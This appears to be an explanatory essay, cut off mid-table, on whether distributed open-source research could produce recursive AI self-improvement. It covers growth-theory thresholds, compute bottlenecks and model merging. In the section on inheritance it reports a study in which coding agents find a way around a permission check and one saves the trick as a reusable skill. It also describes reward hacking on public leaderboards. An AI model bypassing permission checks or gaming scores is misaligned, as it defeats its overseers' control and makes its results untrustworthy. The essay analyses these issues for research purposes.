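# Could Distributed Open-Source Research Drive Recursive AI Improvement Outside Frontier Labs?

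## What a self-improvement loop without an owner would be

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would be better at building the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes Good as writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Today people usually associate the idea with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But much AI development happens in public. Hobbyists, academics and companies download models, change them, and post the results on hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where strangers change them again. If each round of changes made the next round easier, AI could improve recursively with nobody in charge.

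### How a model is made, and what outsiders can do with it

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it in two stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which learns from a vast collection of books, web pages and source code to predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining a large model takes an enormous amount of training compute, which engineers count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Almost all pretraining runs in data centres, although some groups attempt decentralised training, in which machines in many places, with many owners, train one model over the internet.

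In post-training, developers make the base model useful by showing it examples of good answers, or by setting it tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly seek capability gains at this stage. This matters for outsiders because a small team can afford some post-training but can't afford to pretrain a frontier-size model.

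An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers often describe a release as open when they have shared only the weights. A fully open model also includes its training data, code and training logs. With only the weights, outsiders can modify a model but cannot recreate it from scratch. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concedes this limit but argues that open release lets poorly funded researchers build on existing systems.

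Developers can build on an existing model in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data or tasks, such as legal documents or competition mathematics. Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with little or no training. The simplest version averages the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights can stay secret, so a closed commercial model can serve as a teacher for an open one. A model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, compression or adding a small component (an adapter) is a derivative, and its lineage is the chain of models that connects it to the base model.

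Outsiders can also leave the weights alone and work on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and code that make a model into an agent. An agent plans and acts over many steps with tools, for instance by writing code and running experiments. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that people can inspect and edit a harness from outside and that the agent can edit it too. Editing a harness requires only a text editor, so starting an improvement loop there takes the fewest resources.

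### Who counts as outside

Several groups work outside the frontier labs. Hobbyists typically work in the evenings with one or two graphics cards. Academics have shared clusters and a professional reason to publish their methods. Small companies adapt existing models to sell a product, and publish when it suits them.

The well-funded makers of open-weight models have little in common with the rest except that they give their weights away. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. At about the same time, it closed a $3.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had raised about $7.4 billion the month before, according to Li (2026), in *Inside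 DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one of China's largest technology companies. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte consumer card, so hobbyists may legally modify K3 but lack the hardware to hold it.

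Whether AI could improve recursively outside the frontier labs depends largely on whether this last group counts as outside. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and firms with this kind of money are the main reason the gap is so short. If these firms count, outsiders already pretrain models close to the frontier, and the question is partly answered. But when Moonshot uses K3 to help build its successor, that loop has an owner, a company with a board and an office that a government can contact. If such firms are excluded, the question becomes whether everyone else could keep improving models that they could not have pretrained themselves. The two versions of the question can have different answers, and people often cite evidence for one in support of the other.

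### Cumulative progress and recursive improvement

Open AI research accumulates as people reuse one another's code, data and weights, much as scientists and engineers have always built on earlier work. Saying that this research improves AI recursively is a stronger claim. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two.

Sunehag calls the weaker thing cumulative deepening. Achievements get steadily harder to reach from the original starting point but stay within reach of anyone who has the products of earlier work. A toy example shows how this can happen without recursion. A machine must report whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the string grows by one bit each round. Starting afresh, the machine needs n + 1 units of work in round n, because it has to read the whole string. If it keeps the previous answer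 and its place in the string, it needs 2. Over 100 rounds, that is 200 units instead of 5,150. The saving from keeping earlier results grows without limit, but the machine is no better at taking the next step in round 100 than in round 2.

In a self-improvement loop, the system's output also changes the system itself, and the change carries into the next round. A model might write thousands of solutions to mathematics problems, discard those that fail a check, train on the rest, and repeat. This can raise its scores for several rounds. The loop still need not be recursive, since the model may be getting better at mathematics but no better at improving models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, by Wen and colleagues (2026), makes the same point about repeated optimisation in general. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing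 of the 2000s, which reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that expand their capacity to improve.

Sunehag turns that into a condition one could in principle measure. Let w(r) be the least work that a system r needs in order to produce a successor better than itself by some fixed margin. If system r₁ helps to produce r₂, the round shows positive recursive gain when

w(r₂) < w(r₁),

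or when r₂ can manage a larger improvement than r₁ could with the same resources. The margin is relative to the system doing the improving, because a fixed target gets easier to hit as one approaches it and so proves little. Recursive self-improvement means that such gains continue down a chain of systems, each helping to make the next. There is a built-in limit: if the first improvement takes w₀ steps, the cost of an equal improvement can fall at most w₀ − 1 times. A longer run of recursive gains has to come from larger improvements or a change in the information supplied.

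Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Sunehag holds the evaluator fixed along the whole chain. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also rewrite their own standard of what counts as better, and they classify nearly all the work in their survey as more bounded. Sunehag's definition is easier to use for weighing evidence, since an observer can measure little about a loop that keeps changing its own standard.

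*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in self-improvement as purely structural and counts division of labour among many agents as one route recursion could take, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes recursion running through a distributed arrangement of people, AI agents, automated evaluators and machines. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. One can therefore treat an entire community of contributors as the system and apply Sunehag's condition to it. If this year's open models, tools and shared know-how let the community produce a comparable advance with less total work than last year's did, the community has improved recursively, regardless of who owns the parts.

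Drawing the boundary so wide creates two complications. The first is that speed is no longer good evidence of recursive improvement. Sunehag reports that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, logged 7.38 billion commits (saved changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year before. With that much more work going in, progress could accelerate even if each comparable advance took more work than the last. That would be cumulative progress from added labor, but from a distance it would look much like recursive progress.

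The other is the effort of coordination, which now falls inside the system. In another of Sunehag's toy cases, two components each hold one bit and must report whether the bits differ. A single process that sees both bits needs 5 operations, two components with settled roles need 13, and two without roles need 18. Working out who should do what can take more work than the job itself. Matching n workers to n roles by trial can take n(n − 1)/2 trials, or 4,950 for a hundred workers. Volunteers who pick their own tasks avoid some of this, so the numbers are only suggestive, but there is some evidence from real agents. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's estimate that, on one security benchmark, a team of four agents used roughly twice as many tokens as a lone agent to reach the same score, and a team of sixteen used roughly twice as many as the team of four. The larger teams can still finish sooner. An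 ownerless loop would probably need more resources for each improvement than a lab would, and would have to make up the difference with labour and hardware that no single lab could assemble.

### Four tests

A public exchange of models would have to meet four conditions to count as a recursive loop with no owner. Most of the available evidence is relevant to only one or two of them.

*Inheritance* means that gains carry into later models. Recursive self-improvement, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines it, requires a system to retain its modifications and use the revised version in the next round of improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it without keeping a record, so nothing is inherited. The other saves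 it as a reusable skill and uses it again in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs may then learn it too. In an open community, inheritance fails easily because even a good fine-tune contributes nothing to later models if nobody builds on it.

The same example shows why *selection* is a separate matter. The trick was bad, but it spread because the agent got a high score for the job. A loop needs a reliable way to tell good changes from bad ones in every round, or errors accumulate along with the gains. Chen and colleagues found this to be the common bottleneck across their survey. Self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where no program can. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger checkers, of which formal proof verifiers are the strongest and a model's opinion of its own work is the weakest.

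A lab can at least choose its own checker and keep its test questions private. An open community relies on public leaderboards, download counts and reputation, which leaves it exposed to reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on the questions of a popular benchmark. The model climbs the leaderboard, other people merge it into their own models because of its rank, and a year later a whole branch of models has descended from it, even though the original improvement wasn't real.

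*Recursive gain* is Sunehag's condition that the improved system must be better at improving things. Higher task scores cannot establish this by themselves. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), six frontier models revised their own harnesses and gained between 5.6 and 9.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents' work at a computer's command line, with no change to their weights. The paper considers separately whether the revised system is also better at making revisions, and concludes that it is.

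*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on AI for robots, describes the kind of control needed to answer this question. The next round of improvement is run twice, with the same budget and the same learners, but one run withholds whatever the improver has learned so far. If both runs produce equally good results, the learning contributed nothing to the improvement. Nobody can rerun a year of open-source research without last year's models, but researchers can give agents built on last year's open model and agents built on this year's the same research task and budget, which is a fair substitute on a small scale. Wen and colleagues conclude that, across the field, systems retain useful changes and in limited settings get better at producing more of them, but that no study has yet established reliable acceleration.

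The remaining requirement is *independence*, which means the loop has to run without new inputs from frontier labs or large companies. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) describes five small models, each able to fit on one consumer graphics card, that take turns improving programs for machine-learning competitions. The paper calls this recursive self-improvement, in the sense of improvement while the models are running. Better programs pass from round to round, but the models themselves never change, so no later model inherits anything. A hobbyist could run the whole loop at home, although the models come from Alibaba, Mistral, IBM, Google and Meta, which all have their own means of pretraining. Public projects such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which agents edit the code that trains a small language model, also depend on a frontier lab whenever the editing agent is a closed model rented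 from one.

The word "new" matters because a developer cannot take weights back once they are public and widely copied. A community that builds on K3 does not need Moonshot's continued goodwill to keep using it, but does depend on Moonshot, or a firm like it, for later models. If every frontier lab and large company stopped publishing weights and selling access tomorrow, open models would keep improving for a while as people worked through what they had already downloaded. Independence depends on how long that improvement would last and whether each year's gains would be larger or smaller than the year before's.

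## What growth theory says about when shared research compounds

Economists describe research-driven progress with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies. Both sides of the dispute over recursive improvement now apply it to AI. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but with S for research effort, it is

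dA/dt = θ · A^φ · S^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. dA/dt is how fast A rises. S is the research effort, by people or AI agents, that goes into improving the software. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. At φ = 0, a given effort adds the same absolute amount to A, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. A positive φ means earlier discoveries help with later ones, and a negative φ means later ones are harder to make because the easy ideas have already been found. The exponent λ describes how well effort adds up when many people work at once. Doubling the pace takes twice as many researchers at λ = 1 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

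### The threshold

With a fixed research staff, progress would accelerate only if φ were above 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that it falls well below that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI could be different because the product can do research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so S rises with A. If S rises in exact proportion, one can replace S with A in the equation, fold the constant of proportion into θ, and divide by A to get the growth rate:

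(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(φ + λ − 1)

The growth rate climbs as A grows only if that exponent is positive. So progress accelerates only when φ + λ exceeds 1.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the sum is 0.5 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so the first four take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 75 years. With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.3, the sum is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, so the first four take 12, 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months. Ten doublings take seven and a half years. The equation gives infinite efficiency after fifteen years, so it must stop applying before then. With a sum of 0.9, the second doubling would take 12.9 months instead of 11.2, and nobody measures AI software well enough to distinguish the two with much confidence.

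Researchers often combine the two exponents into the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. For φ below 1, r > 1 exactly when φ + λ > 1. The two worked cases have r = 0.5 and r = 1.14.

A loop below the threshold can still be fast. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. The next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. For anyone worried about what open models could do within a few years, the loop's starting speed may matter more than whether it is above the threshold.

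### Many contributors and no coordinator

A lab can assign its researchers to different problems, but open contributors choose their own and often don't know what others are trying. If 100 people each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they try 63 different ideas on average. With 200 people, the average rises to 87. Doubling the number of people therefore increases the number of ideas tried by only 37%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45.

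Even different ideas can overlap in their effects. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without a series of well-known improvements. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but training with all the improvements at once gave only a 7.9-fold saving. Contributors who each report a real gain may therefore add much less to overall progress than their reports suggest.

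Variety raises λ. If the second hundred people bring another 100 ideas, the group tries 127, double the original 63, and λ is back to about 1. An open community is likely to have more variety than any one lab, since its members have different hardware, languages and reasons for taking part. But much of that variety is in what people use models for. A chemist who fine-tunes on reaction data and a hobbyist who adapts a model to Tamil won't repeat each other's work, but neither may do much to make the next model easier to build. For recursive improvement, λ rises only with variety in ways of improving models in general.

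Existing estimates can't settle how duplication and variety balance out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that λ can't be estimated from historical data separately from the other parameters. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI researchers than among people, because copies of one system can coordinate and share databases. A company running thousands of copies on its own servers can gain that advantage most easily. Agents run by strangers would need to share and consult a public record of what others had tried.

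Sharing also takes time. If contributors always work with software that is six months old, S follows A with a lag. A fixed lag doesn't change the threshold, but it prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time. In the λ = 0.8, φ = 0.3 case, the growth rate would eventually rise by about 14% every six months, so progress would still accelerate. Losing a fixed fraction of good results because nobody notices or trusts them also slows progress without changing the threshold.

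The threshold does move if the losses get worse as output grows. As uploads increase, testers could end up checking a smaller share of them, and S would then rise more slowly than A. With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.3, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of A raises usable research effort by more than 83%. This leaves little margin for a community that relies on public leaderboards to sort good changes from bad.

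### Estimates of the returns to research

When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. Most of the early estimates of r come from a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, published by the research group Epoch AI. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. According to Whitfill and Wu, Erdil and colleagues cautiously concluded that φ + λ might exceed 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields.

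Eth and Davidson expect higher returns. They argue that measures of training efficiency leave out improvements made after training, which might double r, and new capabilities, which might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of hardware stays fixed.

Two later efforts use similar methods. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate an explosion with a penalty for parallel labour and an upper limit on how good software can get. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Most of the figures below come from Tadepalli's comparison. The ranges follow different statistical conventions.

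| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, growing hardware | none given | 1–4 |

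All but one of the ranges include 1 or start there. Tadepalli's central figure is about 1.07, which is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year (in natural logarithms) divided by growth in lab staff of 0.86, so a modest error in either number could put it below 1.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can already do all of the research, so people must still do some tasks, and those tasks hold back the rest. Acceleration then requires efficient AI researchers and a share of human-only tasks that shrinks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability because it reflects the input ranges chosen. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of runs. The sceptics' main objection concerns the computing power that experiments use, which the model leaves out.

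### When experiments need computing power

Researchers have to test ideas about training by training something. Whitfill and Wu therefore build S from two inputs, the labour of human and AI researchers and the compute available for experiments. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace the other. They hold compute fixed while AI labour grows:

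- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute and the threshold is still φ + λ > 1.
- If σ equals 1, the condition becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are, and acceleration requires φ > 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant human staff would then already produce accelerating progress. The λ = 0.8, φ = 0.3 case passes when σ is above 1 and fails otherwise. With σ = 1 and γ at two-thirds, for example, the sum drops from 1.1 to 0.57. Ho and Whitfill adjust their own estimates the same way, using lab spending to set compute's weight at about two-thirds. This divides r by three and puts all their central estimates below 1.

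To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 firm-years of data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A simple version of the model gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute would be good substitutes. Another version, in which the useful input was the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is within one standard error of the estimate and would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

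The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research compute was a third of its training compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A constant ratio other than a third would not bias the result, but one that changed over the decade could, especially in the version that counts large experiments.

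In a 2025 post, Epoch AI borrowed an estimate of σ = 0.7 from American manufacturing and argued that an explosion with that value would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers this sceptical argument. Forethought calculates that, with fixed compute, unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress at most sixfold if σ is 0.7 and at most 32-fold if it is about 0.83.

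Forethought thinks manufacturing is a poor guide because AI researchers routinely run small experiments and extrapolate from them, which a washing-machine factory can't do with smaller washing machines. And if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow with A, and the original threshold applies again whatever the value of σ. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are those close to the frontier, which need more compute as frontier models grow. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's compute can support has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

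Whether small experiments predict large ones matters even more outside the labs, where few people can run a near-frontier experiment. If they do, open contributors can do useful research on modest hardware. If they don't, contributors can't find or confirm the most valuable improvements.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* noted that the ceilings also assume a particular balance of labour and compute today. Forethought's figures weight the two equally. A group already short of compute gains less from extra researchers. If compute has four-fifths of the weight, the ceiling falls from sixfold to less than twofold.

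Prompts, harnesses and some kinds of fine-tuning need much less computing power, and both Forethought reports count them as a way around the bottleneck. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that rewrite their own harnesses as a counter to diminishing returns. But improving only the parts that need little compute has limits. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary components whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain has to come from improving the other. A community that keeps refining harnesses around the same base model could progress quickly for a while and mistake this for a self-sustaining loop.

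Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the threshold for current systems. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining even at a company with some of the best models and plenty of compute. But the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

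### Algorithms that reward size

Gundlach and colleagues found that A depends heavily on how much compute the user has, whereas the models so far treat it as the same for everybody. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters, with old and new methods, to find where those gains came from. At this small scale, they could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold.

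Most of the rest seems to have come from two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. The other change was a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023, the methods studied gave a 3,360-fold efficiency gain, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, the gain might be only twentyfold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

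The extrapolation spans about six orders of magnitude, and the exact figures depend on how well the LSTM trend holds. The experiments also left out post-training and everything after 2023, where much of the open community's work lies. Still, the two changes kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the trends by a quarter in either direction.

Scale affects discovery as well as use. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may look unremarkable in a small test. An outsider could therefore invent a method as important as the transformer, test it on one graphics card and discard it. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

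### Who gains from a public finding

Anyone can use a published method, including the frontier labs. Ho and Whitfill treat this as a measurement problem because OpenAI often draws on academic work, so counting only labs' staff and computers misses some of the research behind their progress. Less research passes from the labs to outsiders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists what a frontier company may be able to keep from the rest of the industry: its data, its secret algorithms, and innovations that suit only its own combination of models, hardware and agent software.

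Suppose a lab and an open community have equally efficient software, but the lab has 1,000 times as much compute. If a contributor publishes a method that doubles efficiency, both can do twice as much with their machines, including running twice as many AI researchers. That might mean 100 more for the community and 100,000 more for the lab. Progress speeds up for both, but the lab can still do 1,000 times as much. Because the lab can adopt whatever the community publishes, open research can at best equalize their software, and the lab keeps its full hardware advantage. The lab's unpublished methods add to its lead.

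If algorithms yield larger gains at larger scale, publishing them widens the gap between small and large developers. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the rates of pretraining progress reported by Gundlach and colleagues as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, the same ideas would yield about an 8-fold gain for small developers and a 98-fold gain for large ones.

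Money adds another feedback loop. A company with a better model earns or raises more, buys more chips and trains a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their most complete economic model and think it obviously already operates inside AI firms. Volunteers who give their work away don't benefit from this loop, but a company that publishes its weights and sells services around them can.

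None of this rules out catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* models how developers with small budgets could approach the frontier as hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. It argues that secrecy would slow them, but that they could still approach the frontier in the long run as long as some progress remains shared. Measuring how far open models have trailed closed ones in practice requires the record of published models.

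Some methods may also help small developers more than large ones. Cunningham and colleagues offer an alternative explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' finding. They suggest that algorithms may favour large scale because their developers expected more compute each year and looked for methods that would use it. If so, methods that work best on a few graphics cards may have gone undiscovered because the best-funded researchers had little reason to look for them. Open contributors have a reason to look, and a lab would gain less from copying what they found.

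## Experiments on merging models

Merging is the cheapest way to build on other people's models, and MergeKit, a free toolkit, lets hobbyists use all the popular methods. If strangers can pass improvements to each other without a lab's resources, merging should be the easiest way to do it.

### How a merge works

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy gives what Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call a task vector:

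τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of a model's weights, so τ records how far fine-tuning moved each one. To merge two fine-tuned models, one scales their task vectors and adds both to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

Setting both λs to ½ gives the plain average of the two models.

Averaging has a drawback. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71, so the merged change is weaker than either original. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows the arc between two vectors instead of the straight line:

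SLERP(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) · a + sin(tΩ) · b] / sin Ω

Ω is the angle between a and b, and t runs from 0 (all a) to 1 (all b). If a and b have the same length, the result does too. But people usually apply SLERP to the full weights, and two lightly fine-tuned copies of one base model have nearly parallel weights, so merging them with SLERP gives nearly the same result as averaging them.

TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, deals with interference between models. Small, unimportant changes in one model dilute important changes in another, and changes in opposite directions cancel. TIES has three steps:

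1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total decides the direction.
3. Average only the changes that go in that direction, ignoring zeros.

Suppose a base model has three weights, each equal to 10. Model A is fine-tuned for maths and model B for Japanese. With so few weights, trimming in this example keeps the two largest changes in each model.

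| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | +8 | +6 | −1 |
| Task vector B | +1 | −4 | +5 |
| **Plain average** | **+4.5** | **+1** | **+2** |
| A after trimming | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | −4 | +5 |
| Total, which sets the sign | +8 | +2 | +5 |
| **TIES** | **+8** | **+6** | **+5** |

The averaged model has weights 14.5, 11 and 12, and the TIES model has 18, 16 and 15. Averaging nearly halves A's change to the first weight, because B barely changed it, and almost cancels both models' changes to the second. TIES keeps the large changes in full but discards B's change of −4 to the second weight. If the model's ability in Japanese depended on that change, the merged model has lost some of that ability.

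### Why the parents need the same base

The units inside a neural network have no natural order. Shuffling them along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the network's behavior. Two networks trained from separate random starts can therefore hold the same skill in different places, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Copies of one base model start with the same layout, which fine-tuning mostly preserves.

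Researchers can sometimes match up the units before averaging. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) did this with small image classifiers trained on the same task from different random starts. Matching reduced the error added by averaging from 0.04 to 0.001. But the networks must have the same shape, and models from different developers rarely do.

It is easy to show that models built from the same base model inherit performance from their parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,934 models on Hugging Face and found that knowing a model's parents made its benchmark scores noticeably easier to predict.

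That inheritance ends when the community switches to a new base model. A task vector made for Mistral-7B, a French company's 2023 model that hobbyists merged heavily, is useless to someone working with Alibaba's Qwen. Contributors can carry over their data, tools and knowledge of which recipes worked, but they have to repeat the fine-tuning. Gains from merging therefore accumulate while a base model is popular and lose most of their value when a company releases a better one.

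### What a single merge gains

Ilharco and colleagues merged image models that had each been fine-tuned on one of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or satellite photographs. Merging two models kept 98.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also tried to improve fine-tuned text models by merging them with models that other people had shared on Hugging Face. For each of four tasks, they searched 427 compatible models for the one that helped most, but the average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

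TIES did better than earlier methods in most tests, but its merged models still scored well below the separate specialists. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tests, on the language model T5-large, the merged model averaged 76.9, compared with 88.8 for the specialists and 88.1 for a single model trained on all the tasks.

Merging preserves more of the specialist models' performance when their base model is larger or already instruction-tuned. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) reports 384 merging experiments on Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, merging eight specialists kept 39% of their performance when they came from the plain pretrained model and 86% when they came from the instruction-tuned version. With the instruction-tuned version at 64 billion parameters, plain averaging worked about as well as TIES.

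The PaLM-2 experiments also contain the best evidence that merging can do more than collect the specialists' skills in one model. Merged models usually beat the base model on kinds of task that no specialist had trained on. At 24 billion parameters and above, merges of more than six instruction-trained specialists also beat a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks when tested on these new kinds of task. The suggested explanation is that combining many models averages out the noise in each. Members of an open community could train specialists separately and merge them without sharing their data, but they would still need a strong, large base model.

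Adding contributors helps less and less. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that gains fall roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of specialists in the merge, and that prediction error approaches a minimum set by the size of the base model, however many specialists are merged.

### Searching for better recipes

Most hobbyists choose merge settings by intuition. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, automated the choice. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) merged a Japanese model with two English maths models, all derived from Mistral-7B. An evolutionary algorithm generated settings, scored each merge on 1,069 maths problems in Japanese, and used the best results to choose the next settings. After 1,000 trials, the best merge solved 52.0% of 250 different problems, compared with 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% for the original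 models. Fine-tuning the original models on the same 1,069 problems reached 43.2% at best, and merging with TIES at standard settings reached 4.4%.

The merge solved problems that all three parents had failed, probably by combining one parent's maths with another's Japanese. The problems were translations from GSM8K, a set of English school maths questions, and an answer counted only if the reasoning was in Japanese, so a maths model could work out the right number and still fail. An earlier version of WizardMath, one of the parents, solves 74% of the English test, according to *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025). The merge looks like an example of the "genuinely new compositional skills" that *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) suggests merging can produce. That's useful, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics than the parents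 already had.

Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, later replaced the search for one recipe with a population of merges. Their algorithm pairs each model with a partner that is strong where it is weak, and gives extra credit for solving problems that few others solve. They used it to combine a maths specialist with an agent trained to shop on websites:

| Model | Maths | Shopping | Average |
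|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
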